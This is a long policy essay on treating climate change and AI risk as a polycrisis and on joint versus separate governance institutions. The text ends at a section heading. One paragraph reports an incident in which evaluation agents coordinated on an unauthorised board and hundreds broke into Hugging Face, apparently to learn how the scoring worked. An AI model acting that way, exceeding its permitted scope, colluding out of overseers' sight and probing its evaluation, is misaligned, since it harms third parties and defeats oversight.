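# Climate change and AI risk as a polycrisis, and the case for governing them together

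## What a polycrisis is, and how climate change and AI fit the definition

A polycrisis is a set of crises in different global systems that cause or worsen one another, so that together they do more harm than they would apart. The usual example is 2022, when the aftermath of Covid-19, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and extreme weather drove up food and energy prices at the same time. Nearly every account of the present polycrisis includes climate change, while advanced AI is a more recent addition. Some people now treat the two as parts of one problem and argue that governments should handle them through shared international institutions.

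That argument makes two claims. The first is that climate change and AI make each other's dangers worse, or hit the same weak points. The second is that a single body or procedure should deal with both. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Smoking and asbestos, for example, multiply each other's effect on the lungs, yet countries regulate them under different laws without much trouble. So some people who see strong links between climate change and AI still want separate institutions that stay in contact. Others would rather rank the risks and spend on the worst, and some think the word "polycrisis" explains very little.

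### Where the word comes from

The French sociologist Edgar Morin and his co-author Anne-Brigitte Kern introduced the word "polycrisis" in *Terre-Patrie* (1993), which appeared in English in 1999 as *Homeland Earth*. They saw the vital problem of the age as the "complex intersolidarity of problems, antagonisms, crises, uncontrollable processes", rather than any single threat. On this view, the world's problems sustain one another, and a government that tackles one of them alone will keep running into the rest.

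Few people used the word for the next two decades. From 2013, the sustainability scholar Mark Swilling used it for crises in the world economy that multiply one another's effects. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, applied it to migration, the financial crisis and Brexit, which the European Union faced at the same time, so his use comes close to meaning "many crises at once". After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the historian Adam Tooze used it to describe how the war, the pandemic and climate change were affecting one another. By the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2023, politicians and executives were using it freely, and critics were already calling it a buzzword.

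### The definition, and what it leaves out

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has made the most careful attempt to define "polycrisis". In its *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024) write that a global polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems "become causally entangled in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects".

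In that definition, a crisis is a sudden event or run of events that badly harms a large number of people in a fairly short time, so harm that builds slowly does not count, however severe it is. "Global systems" include food, health, energy and the world economy. The institute works with eight and concedes that other people could draw the boundaries elsewhere. "Causally entangled" rules out coincidence, so an earthquake and an unrelated bank failure in the same week would not be a polycrisis. Finally, the harm has to differ from what the crises would have done separately, and usually has to exceed it. This last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how the same crises would have unfolded separately.

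Lawrence and colleagues go further and say that such crises must be "understood and addressed as a whole". That claim is much or all of the second of the two steps above, and it doesn't follow from the definition.

Polycrisis is easy to confuse with related terms such as systemic risk, which is the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads until the whole system breaks down, as when one bank's default ruins the banks that lent to it. A polycrisis is harm already under way rather than harm that may come. It also involves several systems by definition, while analysts of systemic risk tend to look at one or two.

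Two other terms grade outcomes by severity. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, and one common threshold is the death of at least a tenth of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Either can have a single cause, such as a large enough asteroid. A polycrisis has no minimum severity. The food and energy shocks of 2022 qualify, though they came nowhere near killing a tenth of humanity. A polycrisis could grow into a catastrophe, but it might matter more often as a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. For example, governments busy with famine and unrest at home are probably worse at preventing a war or a pandemic.

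### How a crisis happens

The Cascade Institute's model of a single crisis has three parts: stress, trigger event and crisis. The model can be pictured as a ball in a valley. The ball's position is the current state of a system, such as the world's food supply, and the valley is the range within which that system normally moves. Failed harvests and price jumps constantly move the ball, but other forces push it back. For example, when grain becomes expensive, farmers plant more of it.

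Stresses such as warming or rising inequality build over years or decades. They weaken the forces that push the ball back, so the valley gets shallower even if nothing dramatic happens. A trigger event, such as a storm, an assassination or a large bankruptcy, takes anything from seconds to weeks. It knocks the ball over the rim of the shallow valley, though the ball would have rolled back if the valley were still deep.

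The crisis is the period that follows, when the ball rolls about with no valley to hold it. It lasts until the system returns to its old state or settles into a new one. If the ball returns to the old valley and that valley is still shallow, another crisis is likely. In the model, stress and trigger multiply, so a crisis requires both.

The financial crisis of 2008 shows all of this. Two stresses had built up for years. First, banks and investors around the world traded complicated securities whose value rested on overpriced houses, and few of them could tell what the securities contained. Second, the big institutions held so many of the same securities that a loss at one was likely to mean losses at all of them. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 triggered the crisis by setting off a chain of defaults. A decade or two earlier, the failure of one investment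 bank might not have spread. The crisis ended when central banks rescued the major commercial banks, slashed interest rates and poured money into the economy. The world economy then settled into a new state, with weak demand, slow growth and very low interest rates, and stayed there until Covid-19.

Lawrence and colleagues want analysts to focus on stresses, since triggers are plentiful and almost impossible to predict. Their example is Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, which several leaders blamed on lightning and unattended campfires. Lightning has always struck forests, but the forests had become hotter and drier, and the way people managed them had changed. The advice to focus on stresses seems right but limited. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge in the same guide that no analysis of stresses has yet predicted when or where a system would tip. The valley is a metaphor, and nobody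 has a reliable way to measure how deep it is for the world economy.

In the model, the new valley can be a terrible place, which matters a good deal for AI. Slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries because they were stable, so in the model's terms they were not crises.

### How crises spread from one system to another

The guide uses arrows to show how crises in several systems connect. A stress in one system can add to the stress in another or set off its trigger. A crisis can also do both of these things, or it can act directly on a crisis in another system. The arrows combine into three broad patterns, which the ecologist Juan Rocha and three colleagues identified in 2018 when they compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems.

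A **common stress** is a pressure that acts on two or more systems. For example, an ageing population increases demand for hospital care and shrinks the workforce that pays for it. Health care and the economy both weaken, and they may fail around the same time without either causing the other's failure.

In a **domino effect**, one crisis causes another in one direction only. For example, if oil prices spike and fuel becomes too expensive for farmers to plant or harvest, an energy crisis causes a food shortage.

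In an **inter-systemic feedback**, the effects of a crisis in one system spread to another and then act back on the first. For example, a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, exhausted staff leave, fewer patients get proper care, the disease spreads further, and more patients arrive. Feedbacks can also dampen a crisis, but polycrisis researchers worry about the self-amplifying kind, which can leave a government unable to end either crisis without ending the other.

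The patterns call for different remedies. For a domino effect, it may be enough to stop the first crisis from spreading. Grain reserves, for example, protect people from an oil shock even if the officials who run them don't coordinate with energy ministries. A common stress calls for work on the stress itself, which whoever is responsible for it can do alone. Only a strong feedback between two crises makes them hard in principle to handle separately. The case for governing climate change and AI together therefore depends largely on the kind and strength of the causal link between them, not just on whether one exists.

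### Climate change in the model

Climate change easily fits the definition. It is mostly a stress, and close to a textbook one, because it is global, slow and fairly predictable over decades. A warmer atmosphere also produces triggers by making heatwaves, droughts and cloudbursts more frequent or more severe. Sometimes the stress itself becomes a trigger, when a little more warming tips an ice sheet or a rainforest into a different state.

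There have been many trigger events in 2026. Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* reports that heatwaves, droughts and wildfires in Europe caused more than 30,000 excess deaths, on preliminary estimates, and that a glacier collapse and flash floods killed more than 1,300 people in Nepal in late August. Such effects can also spread to other systems. Pan Yinru (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Bloomberg Economics research on El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which began again this year. Drought affects shop prices through farming and transport, and could add nearly two percentage points to consumer inflation in countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines. This is a domino effect, but climate change is not its only cause, because El Niño is a natural cycle occurring on top of global warming.

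### AI in the model

AI is harder to place, because it can play three different parts.

AI can be a stress. If a few companies or governments control the most capable systems, power gradually concentrates in their hands and other institutions become less able to check it. If fabricated text and video become convincing and easy to produce, people lose the shared facts they need to respond to any emergency, including a climate emergency. There is also a possible parallel with 2008, when banks held the same securities. If banks, hospitals and grid operators all come to depend on the same three or four AI models, a flaw in one model would affect every organization that uses it.

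AI can also be a source of triggers. A cyberattack that an AI system carries out, or helps someone carry out, is a fast event of the kind the model describes, and so is an accident in which an automated system does something its operators never intended. Suppose, hypothetically, that a long heatwave has the electricity grid near its limit, a cyberattack trips it, and hospitals lose their cooling on the hottest day of the year. The same attack in a mild spring might have been only a nuisance. The two risks would be entangled in this case, because neither the heat nor the attack alone would have caused most of the deaths.

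Finally, AI could cause a catastrophe directly, for example if people lost control of systems more capable than themselves or if someone used such a system to design a pathogen. Many of the people most worried about AI have this in mind, but it does not fit the idea of a polycrisis well. Like an asteroid strike, it would need no second crisis. Other crises could make it more likely by distracting governments or pushing companies and armies to deploy systems hastily, but they would then be risk factors for a single crisis.

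### Where the fit is loose

The biggest problem is that the definition covers only crises that are already happening. This is deliberate, since a definition tied to actual events is harder to stretch for political ends than one that includes forecasts. Climate change meets it, having killed tens of thousands of people this year alone. Much of AI risk does not, because the harm has yet to happen. There have been serious AI incidents, but none so far has suddenly and badly harmed a large number of people, as the definition of a crisis requires. Strictly, then, climate change and AI do not form a polycrisis in late 2026. Climate change is part of a polycrisis already under way, while AI is a systemic risk and a growing stress on some of the same systems. Anyone who calls the pair a polycrisis is making a forecast, and it would be better to say so openly. However, a definition that requires harm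 to have already occurred is a poor guide to AI risk, because people might not recover from the first full AI crisis.

The speed of AI development also makes it hard to classify. The model separates stresses, which take years or decades, from triggers, which take weeks at most. AI capabilities change over months, which is too slow for a trigger and very fast for a stress. Stresses are at least somewhat predictable, but that may not be true of AI.

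Polycrisis research is about turbulence, so it has less to offer on terrible outcomes that are stable. Suppose a small group used AI to take power permanently. Many would count that as an existential catastrophe, since humanity's long-term potential would be gone. In the model, though, that outcome is a deep valley, and the crisis is over once the ball has settled there.

The polycrisis frame still works reasonably well for AI's first two roles, stress and trigger, but badly for the third. How much weight to give it therefore depends on which AI dangers a person thinks are most likely, and there is no consensus on that.

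### Where the two risks stand in late 2026

Published temperature figures measure different things. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 level in 2025 and is rising by about 0.27 °C per decade, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026). At that rate it would cross 1.5 °C around 2030, which agrees with the estimate of about four years in Mail & Guardian's *Global warming hits 1.37°C as climate change accelerates, major report finds* (2026). The temperature of a single year also includes natural swings. For January to September 2026, the *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, gives about 1.47 °C. Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitor, expects between 1.56 and 1.61 °C for the full year, according to Down To Earth's *World records hottest October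 in 2026*, and considers 2026 "virtually certain" to be the second calendar year above 1.5 °C, after 2024.

Most of the gap between the two agencies' figures arises because they cover different periods. Nine months at 1.47 °C followed by three at about 1.8 °C would average 1.55 °C, and October alone stood at 1.75 °C. The late rise comes from El Niño, which the WMO expects to reach record strength by December. As the WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, explains in WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026), El Niño releases heat from an ocean that is the warmest ever measured, and adds none to the planet.

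AI has no single measure like this. The nearest is the length of task that a system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale.

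An incident in July 2026 made the trigger role concrete. AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody had asked for. METR believes their main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The incident was still far from a crisis as defined above, because the agents broke into only a company's computers.

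### The main climate institutions

Climate change has had international institutions for more than thirty years, and proposals for governing AI often borrow from them. Governments signed the founding treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992. Nearly every country belongs, and the members meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The thirty-first, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from 356 parts per million in 1992 to 427 by 2025, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate*.

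The Paris Agreement of 2015, another treaty under the convention, commits its members to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions, and no body can punish a country for missing its target. The limits refer to long-term average warming, as Business Standard's *Human activities pushed warming to 1.37 degrees Celsius in 2025* points out, so one or even two years above 1.5 °C do not break the agreement.

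The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is older than both treaties and has no power to regulate emissions. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to tell governments what is known about climate change. Its scientists assess published research and do no new research for the panel. They publish large reports every several years, and government delegates approve the summaries line by line. This process is slow, but it gets governments to agree on the wording of the science before negotiations start. The UN's new scientific panel on AI draws partly on the IPCC's example.

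## The case for governing the two risks together

Joint governance means any standing arrangement in which one body or procedure deals with both climate change and AI. That covers a lot, from a panel of scientists who write one report on both to a council that can give governments orders. Hardly anyone has argued for a body that would handle these two risks and nothing else. The people who come closest worry about global catastrophic risks in general, and climate change and AI are two items on their longer lists. Pieced together from what several of them have written, the strongest version of the argument runs like this:

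1. The same forces drive both risks: competition between states, politicians with short horizons, and private companies powerful enough to resist regulation.
2. Each risk makes the other worse or harder to deal with.
3. Bodies built for one problem neither see the links between the two nor have responsibility for them.
4. Work on both problems draws on the same limited supply of trust, money and diplomatic effort.
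5. A body responsible for the whole would handle the links, and share out the limited supply, better than separate bodies could by staying in contact, and the gain would be worth the cost.
6. Therefore some institution should be responsible for the whole.

The first four are empirical claims about the world as it is now. The fifth is a forecast about an institution that does not exist and a judgement about what is worth paying for. Without it, the links between the risks do not justify joint institutions, but people who favour joint governance often leave it unstated.

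The argument could hold even if some of its premises were false. Suppose climate change and AI had no effect on each other. A joint body might still make sense if the same forces drove both or if money was short. Similarly, a city might send one crew to fix both roads and water pipes, not because potholes cause leaks but because both jobs involve digging up the street.

### The same forces behind both risks

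*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest academic version of the claim about shared causes. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the usual lists of catastrophic risks, which name asteroids, pandemics, AI and so on, cover only hazards, the events and processes that could set off a catastrophe. The damage also depends on vulnerability, meaning whatever makes a society suffer more from a given hazard, and on amplification, the process by which a shock grows after it strikes. In 2021, for example, a single container ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

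A proposed fourth element is latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if countries cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, they would create a danger of very rapid warming that nobody would notice unless the spraying suddenly stopped.

Arnscheidt and colleagues think one connected world system generates most global catastrophic risk. Trade, air travel and shared technology help countries cope with small shocks but make large ones worse. They borrow the image of a hundred ladders tied together against a wall. Each ladder is much less likely to fall than it would be alone, but if one falls, they all fall. As a rule of thumb, they suggest speaking of global catastrophic risk in the singular.

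Arnscheidt and colleagues cite figures suggesting that a small group of actors creates the hazards. Seventy-eight companies and state producers of fossil fuels account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and a handful of companies lead the race in AI. These actors work in systems that reward them for creating risk. An oil company makes money by selling oil, an AI company fears that a rival will get ahead, and the harm from a catastrophe falls mostly on other people. Governments could change those incentives, but they have little reason to prepare for large disasters that have never happened, especially when the next election is two years away.

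This seems right, but the article is a conceptual review with no new data, and "the same forces" is an imprecise phrase. Fossil fuel companies sell to billions of people who need energy for heating, cooking and travel, and have few other ways to get it. Demand for the most advanced AI is growing fast, but no country has spent a century building housing and roads that depend on it. Governments could also intervene at different points. For climate change, these include subsidies, carbon prices and cheap clean power. For AI, Arnscheidt and colleagues mention access to computing power, which a few firms and countries control.

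A shared cause of climate change and AI risk supports a joint institution only if the institution could act on that cause. No international body can lengthen election cycles, so short political horizons are a weak reason to build one. Rivalry between the United States and China is a better reason, since a deal on one risk might make a deal on the other easier to negotiate.

At a press conference on 16 September 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". He called for international cooperation on all three and spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to the UN's news report, carried by Global Issues as *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). The report contains nothing about how the three threats might be linked.

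Six days later, Guterres linked the two risks in his last address to the General Assembly as secretary-general. Último Segundo's *Secretário-geral da ONU alerta para avanço de guerras e IA* (2026, in Portuguese) reports that he described four "tests of power", over war, climate, AI and inequality, and told governments that they faced chapters of one story about power rather than separate crises. The Associated Press account in Hindustan Times, *UN chief says power has polarized the world*, reports that he spoke of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few corporations and individuals, and of people handing decisions to machines. On climate, he described one generation as consuming the future of the next.

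Guterres linked the risks through a common cause. He did not claim that warming makes AI more dangerous or that AI speeds up warming. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist who wrote about the press conference for Arab News, goes further, calling the three threats "interlocking" and saying they can reinforce one another. He reasonably argues that inequality leaves poor people with the least protection against climate disasters and that AI could deepen it, but he offers no mechanism directly linking climate change and AI.

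An open letter of February 2024 from The Elders and the Future of Life Institute puts more emphasis on short-term thinking. The Elders are a group of former presidents and other public figures whom Nelson Mandela brought together in 2007, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. The signatories asked world leaders for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, but they made a separate request for each. They wanted governments to agree on how to pay for the move away from fossil fuels, conclude a pandemic treaty, restart nuclear arms talks and begin building global governance for AI. The letter gives no particular reason to merge these four negotiations.

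### Who is responsible for the links

Some of the links that Arnscheidt and colleagues describe affect recovery. Climate change could make it harder for people to rebuild after another catastrophe, whether or not AI caused it. In the other direction, farmers who rely on AI to run their machinery and plan their planting have one more thing that can fail in a bad year. These links are plausible, but the article doesn't estimate how strong they are, and the case for joint governance depends on their strength because a weak link may not be worth making anyone responsible for.

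Arnscheidt and colleagues observe that there is no world government, and that many catastrophic risks have no "risk owner", someone whose job is to deal with them, who is easy to name. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation founded in 2012, has made the same complaint for years. In the foreword to its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the foundation's strategic advisor writes that climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction and military AI "cannot be addressed in isolated silos".

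The evidence in that report is much stronger for some of these risks than for others. The foreword cites a chapter by Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström for the claim that all the risks are deeply interconnected. Their chapter is about ice sheets, forests, oceans and fresh water. They make a good case that officials cannot protect a stable climate while ignoring land and water, but they do not discuss AI. The report's chapter on AI is about military decisions. The dangers it describes are real, and they connect more obviously to nuclear weapons than to the climate.

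Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026), in *A system under stress*, the report's conclusion, criticise governments for having "one agency for forests, another for oceans, a third for emissions". They note that countries have a coordinated procedure to follow if astronomers find an asteroid with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. No comparable procedure exists for a collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north, a risk they consider far higher.

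The contrast shows a serious gap, but it does not show that joint bodies work better. The asteroid arrangements work because a small group of specialists deals only with asteroids. Other successes that advocates cite were also specialised. Rafizadeh lists nuclear non-proliferation, the ozone layer and pandemic preparedness, each of which has its own treaties or agencies. In his September address, Guterres pointed to the Cold War rivals who learned to manage a shared danger, which they did through agreements about weapons. These examples support more cooperation on each risk, but they give little support to the claim that one institution should handle several.

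There is also some evidence that people working in a body built for one problem can see its links to the other. In July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in Geneva about AI alone, Guterres urged the big AI companies to disclose the full environmental footprint of their systems and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone was responsible for following this up, and the forum cannot make a company disclose anything. This suggests that the problem is less that specialists miss the links than that no one has the job of acting on them.

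### Scarce money, trust and attention

International cooperation is short of money. In January 2026, Guterres told the General Assembly that countries seemed least inclined to invest in cooperation just when they needed it most, and he spoke of "wholesale cuts" in development and humanitarian aid (*‘Peace With Justice’ Must Guide Organization’s Work*, 2026). The UN was already studying mergers among its agencies, including one between its development programme and its project services office. Mineur and colleagues describe the wider system as chronically underfunded and losing legitimacy, and say donors keep the silos in place by funding one issue at a time.

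A joint body could avoid paying twice for the same work, such as modeling what happens when power grids fail. It could also let small countries follow both subjects. A government with four diplomats in Geneva can't send one to every meeting on AI, emissions, food and health, so in practice the large countries write the rules.

Scarcity can also count against governing the two risks together, because a new institution would draw its staff, budget and negotiating time from the same limited supply. A shared office of thirty people might soon save more resources than it used, while a new treaty organisation might use up most of a decade's goodwill before it did anything. The scarcity argument therefore supports modest joint arrangements much better than ambitious ones, and people who use it to argue for a powerful world council need to explain why the council would be worth the resources.

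### What a shared assessment would add

The mildest form of joint governance is a body that studies both risks but has no authority to give orders. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that governments and international organisations set up central risk offices. Among other things, these offices would monitor the factors that contribute to catastrophic risk and assess them all together.

They don't specify who would sit on one. A UN version would probably need climate scientists, AI researchers, and experts in food, health and electricity systems, since most harm from either risk would come through those systems. Governments could nominate the members and approve the summaries, as they do for the IPCC. The office could decide what to study and what to publish.

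Such an office could take on questions that no existing panel fully covers. One is how likely a heatwave and a cyberattack are to bring down the same grid in the same week. Another is how much more damage a faulty AI model could do if countries switch heating and transport to electricity to cut emissions, and grid operators then hand control to a few models. The IPCC could assess these questions only after researchers had published work on them, and then only in its next major report. The UN's scientific panel on AI could study the second question, but it has no special knowledge of heatwaves or future electricity demand.

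The two panels could also do much of this through a joint working group, without a new office. But a permanent office's staff would have to look for combined risks every year, even when nobody was interested.

### What shared coordination would add

A coordinating body can also call the relevant people together, draw up plans and decide who leads in an emergency, but governments remain free to refuse. The central risk offices proposed by Arnscheidt and colleagues would partly fit this description, because they would also act as "risk owners" and plan responses democratically. So would the UN's Emergency Platform, Guterres's plan for convening governments and agencies when a shock hits several systems at once.

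Its members would naturally be senior officials from the agencies that already handle weather, food, health and telecommunications, and government representatives from each region. It would have to involve the companies that run the largest AI models, because in an attack they might be the only ones able to see what their systems were doing. It could decide which agency takes charge, how to spend its own small fund, and what to rehearse, but it would have no power to close a data centre or make a country sell grain.

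Existing bodies rarely run exercises for each other's disasters. A coordinating office could simulate a cyberattack during a drought, discover that two agencies are counting on the same backup generators, and fix that in advance. It could also look for clashes between policies, such as a climate plan that relies on clean power data centres have already bought. Members of the climate convention negotiate emissions and members of the AI dialogue discuss AI, so no one in either forum has the authority to settle that conflict, even informally.

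A softer version is the UN Future Generations Commissioner, which the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research advocates and Mineur and colleagues mention with approval. The commissioner would speak inside the UN for people not yet born, a role meant to counter short-term political thinking. The commissioner could raise climate change and AI together but would have no control over either.

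In 2023, the UN's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, published *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, which proposed six broad "shifts" in how countries cooperate. Climate and nature fall mainly under one shift and digital technology under another. AI also appears in the sixth, which is about anticipating dangers that cross borders. The board wanted stronger governance of climate change and of AI, and better preparation for risks in general, but it did not propose putting the two under one body. People sometimes cite the report in support of joint governance. It does support shared foresight, but its other proposals are closer to separate institutions with better contact.

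### What shared authority would add

The most far-reaching proposals would let one body make binding rules for states on both risks. The best-known is a global resilience council, which the Foundation for Global Governance and Sustainability, a think tank in Brussels, has promoted. The council would be a counterpart to the UN Security Council for non-military threats, including climate change, AI, pandemics and financial collapse.

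Proposals differ on how much power the council would have. A council that only made recommendations would be a coordinating body. One with real authority could, for example, forbid export bans on food during an emergency, require every large grid to keep manual controls, or order governments to suspend an AI service involved in an attack. No climate or AI body can do any of this today. The Paris Agreement has no penalties for missed targets, and the AI forums only hold discussions.

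In principle, the UN Security Council could already make decisions on climate change and AI that bind every UN member, if it found a threat to international peace and none of its five permanent members used its veto. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have had the council treat climate change more systematically as a security risk. A resilience council without vetoes would avoid that problem, but giving it the Security Council's powers would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment.

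Membership would be just as hard to settle. Electing members by region would be closest to normal UN practice, but two countries matter far more than the rest for AI. Rafizadeh notes that the United States holds the large majority of top-tier computing power, with China a distant second. Neither is likely to obey a council that can outvote it on AI, and giving both a veto would make the council much like the existing Security Council. For emissions, many more countries must agree.

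The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, is exploring a Global Climate and Nature Council, which Mineur and colleagues present as an example of institutional creativity. As its name suggests, the council would cover climate change and the protection of nature, which have strong physical links, but not AI, so it does not belong in this group.

Arnscheidt and colleagues are wary of this level. They want governments to restrain the companies and states that create hazards, but they warn that top-down control is not necessarily better. Any system built to govern a complex world, they argue, becomes part of that complexity and could make things worse. They prefer institutions that can adapt quickly. Their article is probably the best academic support for treating the risks as a whole, but it supports assessment and planning much more clearly than it does a world authority. Critics of central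 bodies give similar warnings at greater length.

### A drought and a blackout

To see what each kind of body might do, suppose a country consumes 100,000 tonnes of grain a month. It grows 40,000, imports 60,000 and keeps a reserve of 100,000 tonnes, already milled and stored near the towns.

In an El Niño year, drought hits the country and several of its suppliers. Its own harvest now provides 30,000 tonnes a month. Exporting countries restrict sales to protect their own people, and imports fall to 45,000 tonnes a month. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that such restrictions usually drive prices up further. The country is 25,000 tonnes short each month for four months, until the next harvest. The reserve just covers the shortage, so there is enough bread, though it is expensive.

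Now suppose the year is normal, but attackers use an AI system to find weaknesses in the power grid and exploit them faster than engineers can respond. According to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, Guterres warned the Security Council in 2025 that AI-enabled attacks can disrupt critical infrastructure in minutes. In this scenario, ports and mills can handle only half the usual grain for one month, which leaves the country 50,000 tonnes short. Covering that shortfall uses half the reserve.

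If the attack comes in the fourth month of the drought, the reserve is down to 25,000 tonnes, and only 37,500 tonnes of grain arrive that month instead of 75,000. The total is 62,500 tonnes, more than a third short of the month's needs. Neither shock causes the other, and neither alone would leave anyone without food. They do more harm together because both draw on the same reserve, and whoever chose its size planned for one disaster at a time.

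A shared assessment could have revealed this years earlier, because the arithmetic is simple once the two scenarios are compared. A coordinating body could have had power restored to ports and mills first, and could have warned AI companies in the third month that an attack would be far more dangerous than usual. The companies might then have watched more closely for misuse. AI could also help, since it can be used to anticipate food shortages, as Guterres told the same meeting. A body with authority could have stopped the export bans, and perhaps the attack, if it had acted in time and governments had obeyed.

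However, a reserve of 140,000 tonnes would also have been enough. The country's food ministry could have built it alone, without knowing whether the next blackout would come from an AI system, an ordinary hacker or a storm. The people in charge of food and those in charge of electricity most needed to talk to each other. Climate negotiators had little to offer during the crisis, because cutting emissions takes decades to affect droughts.

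The case for international coordination is stronger when many countries are in trouble at once. If fifty governments all try to build up their grain reserves during the same drought, they bid up the price, and the poorest are priced out first. They need to agree beforehand on who buys, who sells and who gets help. This is a good reason for a shared plan that covers both droughts and cyberattacks, but a much weaker reason to put emissions and AI models under the same authority.

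## The case for separate institutions that stay in contact

Trade policy and climate policy collide when a country taxes imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) handles trade rules, the UN climate convention handles emissions, and neither has authority over the other's area. The two remain separate, but in 2009 the WTO and the UN Environment Programme published a joint report suggesting when such a tax would be legal.

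People who want separate institutions for climate change and AI have this kind of contact in mind. They can accept that each risk worsens the other, and even that the same forces drive both. But they reject the fifth premise of the argument for joint governance, that a single body would handle these links better than separate ones, and by enough to justify its cost.

### Why climate change has no single institution

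Climate change alone has proved too much for one institution to govern. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) describes a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one problem without a single body above them. This complex includes the UN convention and its treaties, the G20's 2009 agreement to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, a World Bank fund against deforestation, deals between pairs of countries, and California's own limits on emissions.

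Keohane and Victor think this happened largely because "climate change" is several problems under one name. Governments have to stop one another from leaving emissions cuts to others, and they have to raise money to help poor countries adapt. They also want different things and became interested in the issue at different times. The European Union built its policy around binding targets, which the United States never accepted. It was easier to set up other arrangements alongside the European approach than to renegotiate everything.

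A single institution also has the faults of a monopoly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for rich countries and let them earn credits by paying for cuts in poorer ones. Keohane and Victor cite studies suggesting that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts. The scheme had no rival, and governments found it very hard to agree on how to fix it. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the group of countries with targets, but the treaty's procedures kept it out.

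A regime complex lets countries sign up to different commitments and drop those that fail. But its parts may contradict one another, and countries may favour whichever forum has the weakest requirements. Keohane and Victor propose six tests: whether the parts fit together, are accountable, are effective, have clear rules, last, and keep up with the science. They judge that the arrangements of 1997 to 2008 did poorly on all six.

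This is an argument for the second-best option. In a 2010 lecture at the London School of Economics, also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane conceded that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better and called regime complexes "the best we can do under present political circumstances". He and Victor would expect a single institution to emerge if the most powerful countries came to want the same thing.

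If climate change is already too varied for one institution to govern, governing AI as well should be even harder for it. This argument seems right about a body with authority over states, but it is much weaker against a shared assessment, because a small office that studies combined risks could be one more part of a regime complex.

### The same reasoning applied to AI

In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick report in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that the search for a single body had faded within a year. They expect a regime complex with at least four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits, and keeping the peace.

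Klein and Patrick think a regime complex suits AI because different jobs need different members. Almost every country should have a say in how the benefits are shared, but strict standards may be possible only among a few countries that already agree, and some bodies will need companies to take part. Governments can also start with voluntary principles, which matters because treaties take years. Klein and Patrick also see drawbacks. Nobody coordinates the institutions, so they can leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and a country that dislikes one forum can set up a rival.

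*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the wider literature and finds similar doubts about an IAEA for AI. Technology changes faster than institutions do, and private companies play a far larger part in AI than they did in nuclear weapons.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) objects that overlapping institutions govern only part of AI. They govern commercial AI, through standards bodies, the EU's AI Act and so on. But American export controls on chips and China's campaign to make its own chips are opposing security policies, not institutions working on a shared problem. If that is right, part of AI, including many of its most dangerous uses, lacks even the loose cooperation that a regime complex requires. However, a joint body for climate change and AI would face the same rivalry and would bring it into climate talks.

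### Many centres of authority

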